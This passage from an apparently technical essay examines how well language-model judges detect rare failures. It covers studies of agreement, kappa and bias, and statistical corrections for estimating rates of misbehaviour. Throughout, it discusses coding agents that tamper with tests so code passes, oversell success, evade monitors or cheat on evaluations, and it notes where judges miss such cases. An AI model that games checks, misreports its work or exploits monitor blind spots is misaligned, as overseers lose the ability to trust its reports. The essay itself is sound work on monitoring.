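| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 92.4% | 0% |

Of the three judges, those that agree more with the human labels catch fewer failures. Someone who wanted to find bad comments and could read 1,100 flagged ones would choose Gemini, which has the lowest agreement.

Judges of this kind also make good and bad models look more alike. People found 13.5% of GPT-4's comments invalid and 4.6% of Claude 3 Opus's. The judge in the first row would report 6.8% and 5.0%, shrinking the gap from 8.9 percentage points to 1.9. It multiplies the gap by *s* + *t* − 1, which measures how well a judge separates positives from negatives and is only 0.21 here.

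### What a vote of judges adds

Pooling the 14 judges' verdicts by majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. A majority vote misses any failure that most of the judges miss. Jain and colleagues therefore tried a minority veto, which rejects a comment if at least four judges call it invalid. It caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones.

The veto did much better at estimating the overall share of valid comments. Jain and colleagues compared each method's estimate with the human figure and took the largest error across the six models, which was 17.6 percentage points for the worst single judge, 4.8 for the majority vote and 2.8 for the veto. But at its rates, the veto would catch about 140 of the 453 invalid comments and wrongly flag about 248 valid ones. Its total of about 388 flagged comments is close to 453 because the false alarms offset most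 of its 313 misses. A regression calibrated on human labels cut the largest error to 1.2 points, but it too corrects only the total, not the individual verdicts.

The 2.8-point figure may also be optimistic, because Jain and colleagues appear to have chosen the threshold of four votes on the same six models. Some of the improvement is also unrelated to judgment. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were missing or in the wrong format. Before the researchers repaired what they could, the majority vote's worst error was 14.8 points, ten of which came from missing verdicts. The veto counts only explicit objections, so these problems hardly affected it.

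The worst single judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%. Too many objections or missing verdicts could cause this underestimate, but a habit of approving everything could not.

Requiring fewer votes to flag a comment would not solve the problem. About 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so flagging every comment that even one judge rejected could catch at most 74% of them, or about 335. Adding judges with the same blind spot would not catch the rest. This rule could also wrongly flag up to 2,300 valid comments, since only 58% of the valid comments had the approval of all 14 judges.

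### Near-zero kappa on two rare violations

*SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on the logs of coding agents that overstep their task. These logs are longer than programming comments and closer to the tampering example. The benchmark uses a judge for four checks: whether the agent read the files it needed and no others, whether it did what the user asked, whether it changed its computing environment unnecessarily (for instance, by installing packages), and whether it wasted resources (for instance, by repeating a failing command).

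To validate the judges, Do and colleagues compared them with the majority label from three annotators on 200 runs. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on file reading. On the environment and resource checks, it agreed with the majority label on 92.5% and 93.5% of runs, but kappa was −0.01 and −0.02. The researchers attribute these near-zero values mainly to the kappa paradox, in which one dominant label pulls kappa down despite high agreement.

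The per-class counts would show whether that is fair. The study reports only agreement and kappa, but if both come from the same 200 labels, the counts can be worked out from them. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 98% agreement on the environment check means four disagreements, and the figures for all three judges fit only if the sample contains exactly one violation. The same reasoning gives three violations for the resource check.

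| Check | Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Violations found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 14 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 3 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 1 | 51 |
| Resources | Gemini-3-Flash | 93.5% | −0.02 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 0.01 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

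On this sample, kappa is accurate but the agreement rates are misleading. Gemini and Claude found none of the four violations. DeepSeek found two, but it flagged more than half of all runs for wasting resources, so flagging runs at random at the same rate would have found about as many.

The sample still gives almost no information about how many violations the judges would catch in general. Missing three out of three is compatible with a true sensitivity of up to about 70%. A single item can also change the result substantially. If one of Claude's three environment flags had marked the real violation, its kappa would have been 0.50 instead of −0.01. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within 10 points, the researchers would need about 90 violations. At a rate of one violation per 200 runs, they would have to label about 18,000 randomly chosen runs or deliberately collect runs with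 violations.

The sample gives better evidence about false alarms, because it contains nearly 200 clean runs. Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as the benchmark's judge for its average agreement of 88.6%, but annotators rejected all 14 of its environment flags. Allowing for chance, its precision on this check is unlikely to be above about 23%. It flagged 7% of the runs in the sample, close to its average across the benchmark's main results, whereas annotators marked 0.5%. The same judge produced one of the study's headline findings, that an agent compromised its environment in 53% of runs in one setting. Violations may be common in that setting, but this validation gives no reason to trust the figure.

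Some of the false alarms may reflect different definitions used by the judge and the annotators. The annotators had instructions to mark wasted resources only when the waste was clearly unnecessary, and to label ambiguous cases as clean. The judge's prompt contains no such instruction, so a judge could follow it perfectly and still disagree with the annotators on every borderline run.

Rarity doesn't explain all the poor results. On two checks where the less common label was not very rare, Claude and DeepSeek did barely better than chance or no better. On file reading, each agreed with people on 85% of runs, with kappas of 0.08 and −0.01. The same arithmetic implies that people gave the less common label to 29 of the 200 runs, so always giving the other label would have produced 85.5% agreement. On following instructions, where the less common label covered roughly 30 to 50 runs, the two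 judges' kappas were −0.12 and −0.03.

Gemini's score of 0.85 on file reading shows that a judge can do well when one label is fairly uncommon. This task was easier, though, because the prompt lists the files the agent should have read, and the judge only has to look for them in the log.

### Agreement and kappa computed on different items

A much larger study, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), seems to show that agreement with people overstates judges' ability almost everywhere. The study tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where a judge picks the better of two answers or calls a tie, kappa was 34 to 41 points below the rate of exact matches with people. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, matched people 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.49. Norman and colleagues call this gap kappa deflation and attribute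 it to chance agreement.

Correcting for chance cannot produce a gap that large. The study puts chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, because there are three labels. Kappa would then be

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

and not 0.49. Even if there were only two equally common labels, it would be 0.70.

The two figures probably cover different items. The exact-match rate leaves out comparisons that people called ties. Kappa appears to cover all 2,391 comparisons, so rarely calling a tie lowers a judge's kappa but not its exact-match rate. Zheng and colleagues' results support this reading, since GPT-4's agreement with experts fell from 85% to 66% when ties were included. With chance agreement at one third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49, the same as Opus's. On these figures, ties account for about 19 points of the 36-point gap and the correction for chance accounts for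 17.

The gap also doesn't measure what happens when failures are scarce. Chance agreement rises as labels become more lopsided, although Norman and colleagues write that balanced labels raise it. In MT-Bench, judges compare two answers, and neither position holds the better answer nearly every time. A kappa of 0.49 there reflects how often judges disagree with people, especially about ties, and is little evidence of whether they would notice one bad transcript in a hundred.

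A different part of the study does involve an extreme imbalance. The standard software for RewardBench, another of the three benchmarks, always shows the better answer first, so every correct label is "A". Kappa is then zero for any judge, even one that always answers "A" and so matches the labels perfectly. The fault is in the test set, because no statistic computed on the original order can distinguish a good judge from one that never reads the answers. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, kappa ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

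Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench by kappa but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness rather than preference. A good result on preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can detect errors. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on repeated items, with a reliability of 0.99, but it also had the strongest bias towards one position. Consistency doesn't show that a judge can detect failures, because a judge may miss the same ones every time.

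### Agreement for the wrong reason

A judge can also agree with people because it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this with apologies. Language models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies are common in safe answers but don't make them safe.

Eleven judges compared model answers to 576 prompts about subjects such as self-harm and misinformation with copies that differed only in an added opening sentence of apology. For each pair, they had to say which version was safer. The right verdict is a tie, because the apology doesn't remove any harmful content. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always judged the apologetic version safer, with a net preference of 97 points, and GPT-4o favoured it by 83 points. Command R favoured the original by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

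The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test, where judges compared answers from two different models. Adding apologies to all of one model's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points. Swapping the order of the answers had a larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Adding a fake source to an answer made several judges more critical of it, while making an answer longer without changing its meaning had little effect. The judges were all older models, so these results may not apply to current ones.

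Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if 80% of the safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, high agreement with people cannot show whether a judge recognises danger or just apologies. They also found that judges that agreed more with people were not necessarily harder to fool. Panels of carefully chosen judges agreed more with people and were harder to fool, but apologies and similar features still influenced them.

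The same thing could happen in a search for tampering. People find tampering most easily when the agent admits it, for example by writing that it will change the test so the code passes. If most of the labelled positives come from such runs, a judge that looks for admissions will seem sensitive. It will miss agents that edit a test without comment, but those cases are probably missing from the labelled set too.

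Later work suggests that such features are common in well-known test sets. Chen and colleagues (a different team) used a simple program to predict labels from surface features. It matched 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. Guessing between two answers would match 50%, and Norman and colleagues' judges matched people 79–85% of the time. If the items are comparable, the program's best result was about half as far above chance as the best judge's.

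Trying to remove such a feature can reverse its effect instead. One part of RewardBench required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, so that judges couldn't succeed by preferring longer answers. As a result, the shorter answer was correct in 59.7% of pairs, and judges could still do better than chance by preferring shorter answers.

A program's ability to exploit these features doesn't prove that judges do the same, so Chen and colleagues also tested whether judges respond to what they are supposed to assess. They made small edits to scientific claims, and people decided which edits made a claim go further than its evidence. At a comparable level of stability, seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The judges detected edits that widened a claim to new situations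 more often than edits that made it more certain, for instance by deleting a hedge.

This resembles the result for programming comments, where judges also rarely objected to things they should have rejected.

### Counts in real transcripts

Researchers have begun to use judges to count rare misbehaviour in the logs of real coding agents. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 sessions, some from the public SWE-chat dataset and the rest from Transluce's own work. The judge, Claude Opus 5, looked for overselling, in which the agent claims more success than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, in which the agent weakens the review of its work without permission.

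| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

The rates for SWE-chat correspond to roughly 95 and 86 flagged sessions. Transluce mainly wanted to avoid false alarms among them. It ran its instructions on 100 random sessions, had people spot-check the cases flagged as severe, and compared the results with a small hand-labelled set. It then used a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to generate arguments against each severe flag, and people reviewed the cases where the two models' verdicts differed.

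This procedure should raise precision, but it doesn't measure it. Transluce's own sessions provide further evidence, because the judge flagged almost nothing in them and so must have raised almost no false alarms. If its false-alarm rate was similar on SWE-chat, only a handful of the flags there would be wrong. However, the two sets of sessions may differ too much for that comparison to hold.

The checks provide much less evidence about missed cases. A second model that argues only against flags can remove them but not add any. At the reported rates, a random sample of 100 sessions would contain about two severe cases of each behaviour, too few to estimate sensitivity. If the judge caught half of the severe cases and raised no false alarms, the true rates on SWE-chat would be nearly 4%. If it caught only a quarter, as the judges of programming comments did, they would be above 7%. A quarter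 is probably too pessimistic, because Opus 5 is a far newer model and worked from much more detailed instructions. Even so, the published rates are better read as what the judge found than as how often agents misbehave.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a similar approach to search its old evaluation logs for agents that had cheated, either by finding the solution elsewhere or by exploiting the way the task was scored. It had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it used language models to review them. People then confirmed each case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. The published cases should therefore contain few false alarms, but this check does not measure how many cases the search missed.

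To find the cases a judge missed, people have to read transcripts it left unflagged, which is slow when the behaviour is rare. CAISI warns that spot checks may not catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating. In the tampering example, the blind judge flags 357 transcripts and leaves 9,643 unflagged, 40 of which contain tampering. Someone who read 300 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have a 29% chance of finding no tampering. If they found none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged transcripts contain it. The judge could still have missed as many as 96 cases, which would make its sensitivity as low as 38%.

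Jain and colleagues suggest concentrating human labelling on cases where judges disagree, which would produce more informative labels for the same amount of reading. But this would be a poor way to look for missed cases, because no judge objected to about a quarter of the invalid comments in their study, and a reviewer who read only the disagreements would never see those. A laboratory also needs to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, or to have a set of known positives that it found without using the same judge.

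### Why the judges erred

Jain and colleagues call their main finding an agreeableness bias. Their figures are compatible with a simpler explanation than the character trait this name suggests. A judge may give each comment a suspicion score and object only when the score exceeds some threshold. A high threshold leads to few false alarms and many misses, whatever the reason it is high.

A standard model from signal detection theory separates the threshold from the ability to tell good comments from bad. It assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for valid and invalid comments. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is

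$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(s) + \Phi^{-1}(t)$$

where *s* is sensitivity, *t* is specificity and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A larger distance means a more discerning judge.

A judge with 25% sensitivity and 96% specificity has a *d*′ of 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught more than twice as many invalid comments, has a *d*′ of 1.07. Under this model, the two discriminate about equally well, and the whole difference comes from Gemini's lower threshold for objecting. The four-vote veto reaches 1.20, so combining 14 judges improved discrimination only a little. These values assume bell curves and would change with a different shape, but differences in how readily the judges object are enough to explain the results.

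If the threshold is the problem, the prompt may be part of the cause. Jain and colleagues did not deliberately add a cue, but their prompt describes the author of the comments as a teaching assistant and that author's program as "fixed". Its worked example also shows a valid comment, although the prompt warns that comments may be invalid. Experiments with labels, examples and reviewers' notes have shown that details like these can shift a judge's verdicts. Alternatively, the invalid comments may be hard to recognise because the judge has to work out what the student's code does. A comparison with human labels can't distinguish these explanations, since both produce the same table of hits and misses.

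The same uncertainty applies to the agent logs. Do and colleagues noticed that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs, and suggested that judges lose track of what has accumulated in the log. That is plausible, but long runs also give an agent more chances to do something ambiguous, and they may be harder for people to label.

Rerunning the judges with a prompt that attributes the comments to an anonymous source instead of a teaching assistant would help to separate the explanations. Jain and colleagues have released their data, including the 453 invalid comments. If the judges caught many more of these without raising more false alarms on the valid comments, the teaching assistant's authority would explain some of the misses. If false alarms rose as well, the new prompt would only have lowered the judges' threshold for calling a comment invalid.

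## Correcting a judge's count of rare behaviours

The four-vote veto that Jain and colleagues tried came close to the true number of invalid comments because its misses and false alarms happened to offset each other. A laboratory that knows its judge's error rates can instead estimate the number of real cases from the number of flags, although it still won't know which transcripts contain them.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

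Epidemiologists face the same problem with medical screening tests, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. A judge's flags are a mixture of real cases it caught and clean transcripts it wrongly flagged. If *π* is the true rate, *s* the sensitivity and *t* the specificity, the judge flags on average a share

$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)$$

of the transcripts. Collecting the terms in *π* gives *p* = *π*(*s* + *t* − 1) + (1 − *t*), and therefore

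$$\pi = \frac{p+t-1}{s+t-1}$$

The numerator is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator measures how well the judge separates positives from negatives, and dividing by it corrects for missed cases.

The blind tampering judge, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.97, flags 3.57% of the transcripts. The corrected rate is (0.0357 − 0.03) / 0.57, or 1.0%, which matches the true rate.

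The laboratory has to estimate *s* and *t* from a calibration set of transcripts that have trusted labels and that the judge has also assessed. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies the estimator to language-model judges in this way and states its assumption that, given the true label, the judge behaves the same on the calibration set as on the transcripts it is counting. The researchers consider this realistic because evaluators normally use the same judge and prompt for both, but a leaked label violates the assumption.

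### A leaked calibration set

Suppose the calibration prompts contained the true labels, and the judge copied them often enough to reach a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.994. The judge has no labels to copy for the 10,000 new transcripts, and it flags 3.57% of them, as before. The laboratory now calculates (0.0357 − 0.006) / 0.914 and reports a tampering rate of 3.2%, more than three times the true rate.

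Nearly all of this error comes from specificity. The real false-alarm rate is 3%, but the laboratory believes it is 0.6% and counts the other 2.4 percentage points as tampering. With these figures, the reported rate is about 2.6% plus 0.62 times the true rate, so an agent that never tampered would appear to do so in 2.6% of its runs. Differences between agents would also shrink, with true rates of 1% and 5% reported as 3.2% and 5.7%.

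Other mismatches between the two prompts can cause larger errors. The next table uses the same toy model of copying, with a true rate of 1%.

| Cue in the calibration prompts | Cue in the prompts for new transcripts | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.0% |
| True label, *c* = 0.8 | None | 3.2% |
| "No misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.8 | None | 26% |
| None | "Misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.05 | 9.5% |
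| None | "No misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.8 | −4.0%, reported as zero |
| "No misbehaviour expected", *c* = 0.8 | The same | 1.0% |

The last row shows that a cue does not shift the average estimate if it affects both sets equally. It still makes the estimate less reliable, because the judge separates tampered from clean transcripts much less well, and dividing by 0.114 instead of 0.57 magnifies any error in the calibration.

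A reviewer's note or an earlier verdict can also stay in the prompt if it is present equally often, and correct equally often, in both sets. Notes are unlikely to meet this condition, because the transcripts people have labelled are often the ones people have also commented on.

A laboratory can fix a leaked calibration set by stripping the labels from the prompts and running the judge on the same transcripts again, without relabelling them. If it has inherited the calibration figures and can't rerun the judge, it can still check for a leak, provided the calibration transcripts were a random sample. The judge should flag about the same share of them as of all the others. With the leak, it flags 1.5% of the calibration transcripts and 3.6% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000, that is about 15 flags instead of the expected 36, a gap too large to put down to chance.

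Labels can also leak in the opposite direction. If annotators see the judge's verdict before they decide, as the annotators in AgentJudgeBench saw the program's scores, they may copy it. Both error rates are then underestimated, so the correction shrinks and the corrected estimate moves towards the raw 3.57%.

### How many labelled transcripts the correction needs

Even an honest calibration set may be too small. The variance of the corrected rate, as given in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, has one term for each quantity that the laboratory estimates:

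$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{t(1-t)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+t-1)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of transcripts the judge assesses, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of clean and tampered transcripts in the calibration set. At 1% prevalence the factor (1 − *π*)² is almost 1 and *π*² is 0.0001, so the precision of the laboratory's specificity estimate matters most.

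If the laboratory estimates the judge's specificity from 200 clean transcripts, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected rate a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of 2.1 percentage points, twice the rate that the laboratory wants to measure. The laboratory should expect six false alarms among the 200. If it sees four, the corrected rate is 2.7%, and if it sees eight, the corrected rate is −0.8%.

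To bring this standard error down to 0.25 points, the laboratory needs about 14,000 clean transcripts, which is more than the batch it set out to assess. It might get clean transcripts easily by running the agent without permission to edit the tests. But a judge probably raises many of its false alarms over honest edits to tests, and these transcripts would contain no such edits, so the specificity measured on them would be too high.

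Tampered transcripts matter much less to the count. A hundred of them reduce the contribution from sensitivity to 0.09 points, but they are hard to find. A random sample of 300 transcripts contains three tampered ones on average, and about 5% of such samples contain none, which leaves the laboratory unable to estimate sensitivity. With three, the estimate can only be 0, a third, two-thirds or 1. Even if the specificity were known exactly, the corrected rate would be 1.9% if the judge found one of the three and 0.6% if it found all three.

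A test of whether a cue changes detection therefore needs many positive labels, while a count needs mostly negatives. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a rule for dividing labels between positives and negatives after a small pilot. The rule assumes an accurate judge. For the tampering judge, it gives about 7 clean transcripts for each tampered one, whereas minimising the variance formula directly gives about 34. The difference hardly matters, because with 1,000 labels the calibration contributes a standard error of about 1.0 point at either ratio, compared with 1.3 under an equal split.

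The same researchers give a confidence interval that combines all three sources of uncertainty. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts for each class, so that a small calibration set can't produce an estimated error rate of exactly zero. They simulated 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, with 200 calibration items and a judge that was right on 70% of one class and 90% of the other. The 95% interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two answers, the corrected interval contained the true rate in 95–99% of trials.

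A valid interval can still be too wide to be of much use to the laboratory. If the laboratory calibrates the tampering judge on 200 tampered and 200 clean transcripts and sees exactly the expected number of errors, the interval runs from zero to about 4.6%.

### Labelling a random sample instead

Someone who has paid people to label transcripts could ignore the judge and simply count the positives among them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when that is better. For a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity *q*, an unlimited supply of transcripts to judge, and a large number of human labels, the corrected estimate has the lower variance only if

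$$\pi(1-\pi) \ge \frac{q(1-q)}{(2q-1)^2}$$

At a prevalence of 50%, a *q* of about 86% is enough. At 1%, the judge needs slightly more than 99% on both.

The tampering judge is far from that. People would have to label about 1,600 random transcripts to estimate the rate directly with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, and about ten times as many to reach the same standard error with the Rogan-Gladen correction. The correction therefore makes poor use of labels for counting a behaviour this rare. It is more useful to a laboratory that already has a large calibration set and wants to apply it to many batches.

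### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines human labels with the judge's verdicts, and its estimate is never much less accurate than one from the labels alone. It estimates the judge's average error directly, without using the judge's sensitivity or specificity. If the judge flags 3.57% of the transcripts in a random labelled sample and people found the behaviour in 1.0%, the judge overestimates the rate by 2.57 percentage points, and the laboratory subtracts that amount from the flagged rate in the unlabelled transcripts.

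A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight *λ* that controls how much the judge counts:

$$\hat\pi = \bar y + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

where *ȳ* is the share of positives among the labelled transcripts, and the bracket is the judge's flagged rate in the unlabelled transcripts minus its flagged rate in the labelled ones. The original method sets *λ* to 1. A *λ* of 0 ignores the judge, and PPI++ chooses the value with the lowest variance.

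Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that, with large samples, the original method is more precise than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, in which case the two are equally precise. They also proved that for yes-or-no labels, no well-behaved estimator can be more precise than PPI++ without further information. In their simulations, which used true rates from 10% to 90%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge was right 60% of the time.

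They then compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, using two judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They used a random 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals for Rogan-Gladen were 0.76–0.96 wide, so they barely narrowed down a share that must lie between 0 and 1. The intervals were 0.35–0.44 wide for the original prediction-powered method and 0.27–0.30 wide for PPI++.

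That ranking is clear, but a 10% sample is only 41 to 49 votes, and those votes alone would give a standard interval about 0.23–0.26 wide. The judges seem to have added nothing to the human labels on these comparisons.

Theory predicts little benefit for the tampering judge too. The most that PPI++ can gain depends on the squared correlation between the verdicts and the true labels:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{(s+t-1)^2\,\pi(1-\pi)}{p(1-p)}$$

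The squared correlation between this judge's verdicts and the laboratory's labels is 0.09. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ therefore reduces the variance by 9%, about as much as labelling 1,100 transcripts instead of 1,000 would.

The choice of method also depends on how the laboratory selected the labelled transcripts. Chen and colleagues assume a random subset of the data, so that whether a person labels an item does not depend on its true label or the judge's verdict, and they leave other cases to future work. The Rogan-Gladen estimator does not require this. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports simulations with different true rates in the calibration and test data, in which Rogan-Gladen was unbiased but the competing estimators, including the original prediction-powered method, were not. For the tampering judge, if half the calibration transcripts contain tampering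 and the laboratory treats them as a random sample, Rogan-Gladen still gives 1.0%, while the original prediction-powered method gives 22%.

### Limits on the judge's error rates

With few labels, an estimator can produce error rates that the judge is unlikely to have. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to prevent this. Their method looks for the true rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, but only considers error rates within 75% credible intervals (ranges that should contain the true value with 75% probability) calculated from the labelled data. These intervals are wide when labels are few and become narrower as labels accumulate.

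The limits add a little bias but reduce variance. On comments labelled for toxicity and answers labelled for safety, the method reduced the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that groups the items by the judge's confidence and treats each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The largest gains came when labels were scarce.

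Shen and colleagues also showed that if the assumed error rates are wrong, the estimate is biased, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias. At prevalence *π*, an error in the false-alarm rate matters (1 − *π*)/*π* times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, or 99 times as much when prevalence is 1%. Their proof covers fixed values rather than intervals, and it doesn't account for using the same labels for both the limits and the estimate.

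A leaked calibration set produces this kind of error. With the labels visible, the judge would raise about 6 false alarms in a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, which would put the limits on its false-alarm rate at roughly 0.4% and 1.0%. The true rate is 3%, far outside these limits. The method can't raise its estimate enough to explain the extra flags in the other 9,000 transcripts, so it counts most of them as tampering.

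The table compares the methods when people label a random 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts. The standard errors come from the published variance formulas and are rough because such a sample contains only about ten positives. The last column gives the average result if the judge saw the true labels of those 1,000 transcripts.

| Method | What has to hold | Standard error, points | Estimate after the leak |
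|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The labelled transcripts are a random sample | 0.31 | 1.0% |
| PPI++ | The same, and the judge works the same way on both sets | 0.30 | 2.1% |
| Constrained likelihood | As for PPI++, and the limits contain the judge's true error rates | 0.23 at best | 2.5% |
| Original prediction-powered inference | As for PPI++ | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| Rogan-Gladen | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets | 1.04 | 3.2% |

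The 0.23 assumes that the laboratory knows the judge's error rates exactly. The leak does the least harm to the methods that rely least on the judge. It makes the judge look better than it is, which raises the weight PPI++ gives it from 0.15 to 0.55.

### Borrowing a calibration from another agent

A laboratory that tests a new agent every few weeks will want to reuse its calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can fail badly, even though the Rogan-Gladen correction seems to allow it by treating sensitivity and specificity as properties of the judge. The error in the estimate is roughly the error in the reused specificity divided by *s* + *t* − 1, known as Youden's *J*.

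Suppose two agents each tamper in 1% of runs, but the second makes legitimate edits to its tests more often, so the judge's specificity is 97% for the first agent and 96% for the second. Correcting the second agent's count with the first agent's calibration gives an estimated tampering rate of 2.7%.

Fiedler tested this with real judges on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a *J* of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma's lead.

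| Method | Estimated lead, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave an estimate further from the truth than the uncorrected one, and its interval strongly favoured the wrong model. The PPI++ estimate favoured the right model but put its lead at three times the true size.

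Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference in *J* between models, with intervals, before trusting a comparison. These figures gave clear warning in biology, but they don't guarantee that a comparison is sound. On the mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared Rogan-Gladen estimate put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically level.

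A leaked label would not show up in either figure. Fiedler acknowledges that these checks miss some mismatches between calibration and test data, but a leak would also improve both figures and so remove the warning signs. If the judge in the biology test had copied the true labels 80% of the time during calibration, its *J* would have risen to 0.82 for Gemma and 0.88 for Qwen, and the difference would have shrunk from 0.29 to 0.06, even though the judge itself was no better.

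### Sampling likely positives on purpose

When positives are rare, people who label random transcripts spend nearly all their time on clean ones. They can see more positives by oversampling suspicious transcripts. To avoid biasing the result, they record each transcript's chance of selection and weight it by the inverse, so a transcript with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate what share of all views goes to content that breaks a given policy. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model, plus a small constant so that every item can be selected. A language model labels the selected items, and the estimate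 weights each label by the item's views divided by its chance of selection. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone.

A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the score less informative in a simulation, the interval widened by up to 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value.

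Relying too heavily on the score when sampling widens the interval, however. In a simulated population where 0.5% of items broke the policy, multiplying each item's chance of selection by its score raised the share of violations in the sample to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. Multiplying by the score's fourth power instead made the interval 2.9 times as wide as this narrowed one. A violation with a low score then has almost no chance of selection, and if it is selected, its weight is so large that it dominates the estimate. Evaluators can detect this problem with the effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*² for weights *a*, which estimates how many equally weighted items would be as informative. With the fourth power, it was about 1% of the number of labels.

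The weights correct for how the sample was chosen, but not for the labeller's mistakes. Dobi and colleagues publish the uncorrected rate when the false-alarm rate is less than about a tenth of it, and otherwise apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. For the tampering judge, the false-alarm rate is 84% of the uncorrected rate. The items people check to estimate the error rates have to come from the same weighted sample, because a judge may err more often on risky content than on a convenient set of examples.

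A laboratory could use the tampering judge as its risk score. People would read all 357 flagged transcripts and a random 600 of the 9,643 unflagged ones, counting each of the 600 as 16 transcripts. They would find the 60 cases the judge caught and, on average, two or three of the 40 it missed. The estimate would have a standard error of about 0.25 points, compared with 0.31 for a random sample of the same size. The gain is modest because the estimate depends on the few missed cases they find, each of which adds 16 to the count. However, they would find about 62 positives, compared with 10 in the random sample, and could tell the laboratory which transcripts those are.

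### Why agreement on an enriched sample does not carry over

Figures from such a sample describe only the sample until the laboratory applies the weights. The table shows the unweighted figures the laboratory would calculate for the sample just described and for a set of 200 tampered and 200 clean transcripts.

| | All 10,000 transcripts | 357 flagged and 600 unflagged | 200 tampered and 200 clean |
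|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.6% | 69% | 78.5% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 96% | 60% |
| Specificity | 97% | 67% | 97% |
| Precision | 17% | 17% | 95% |

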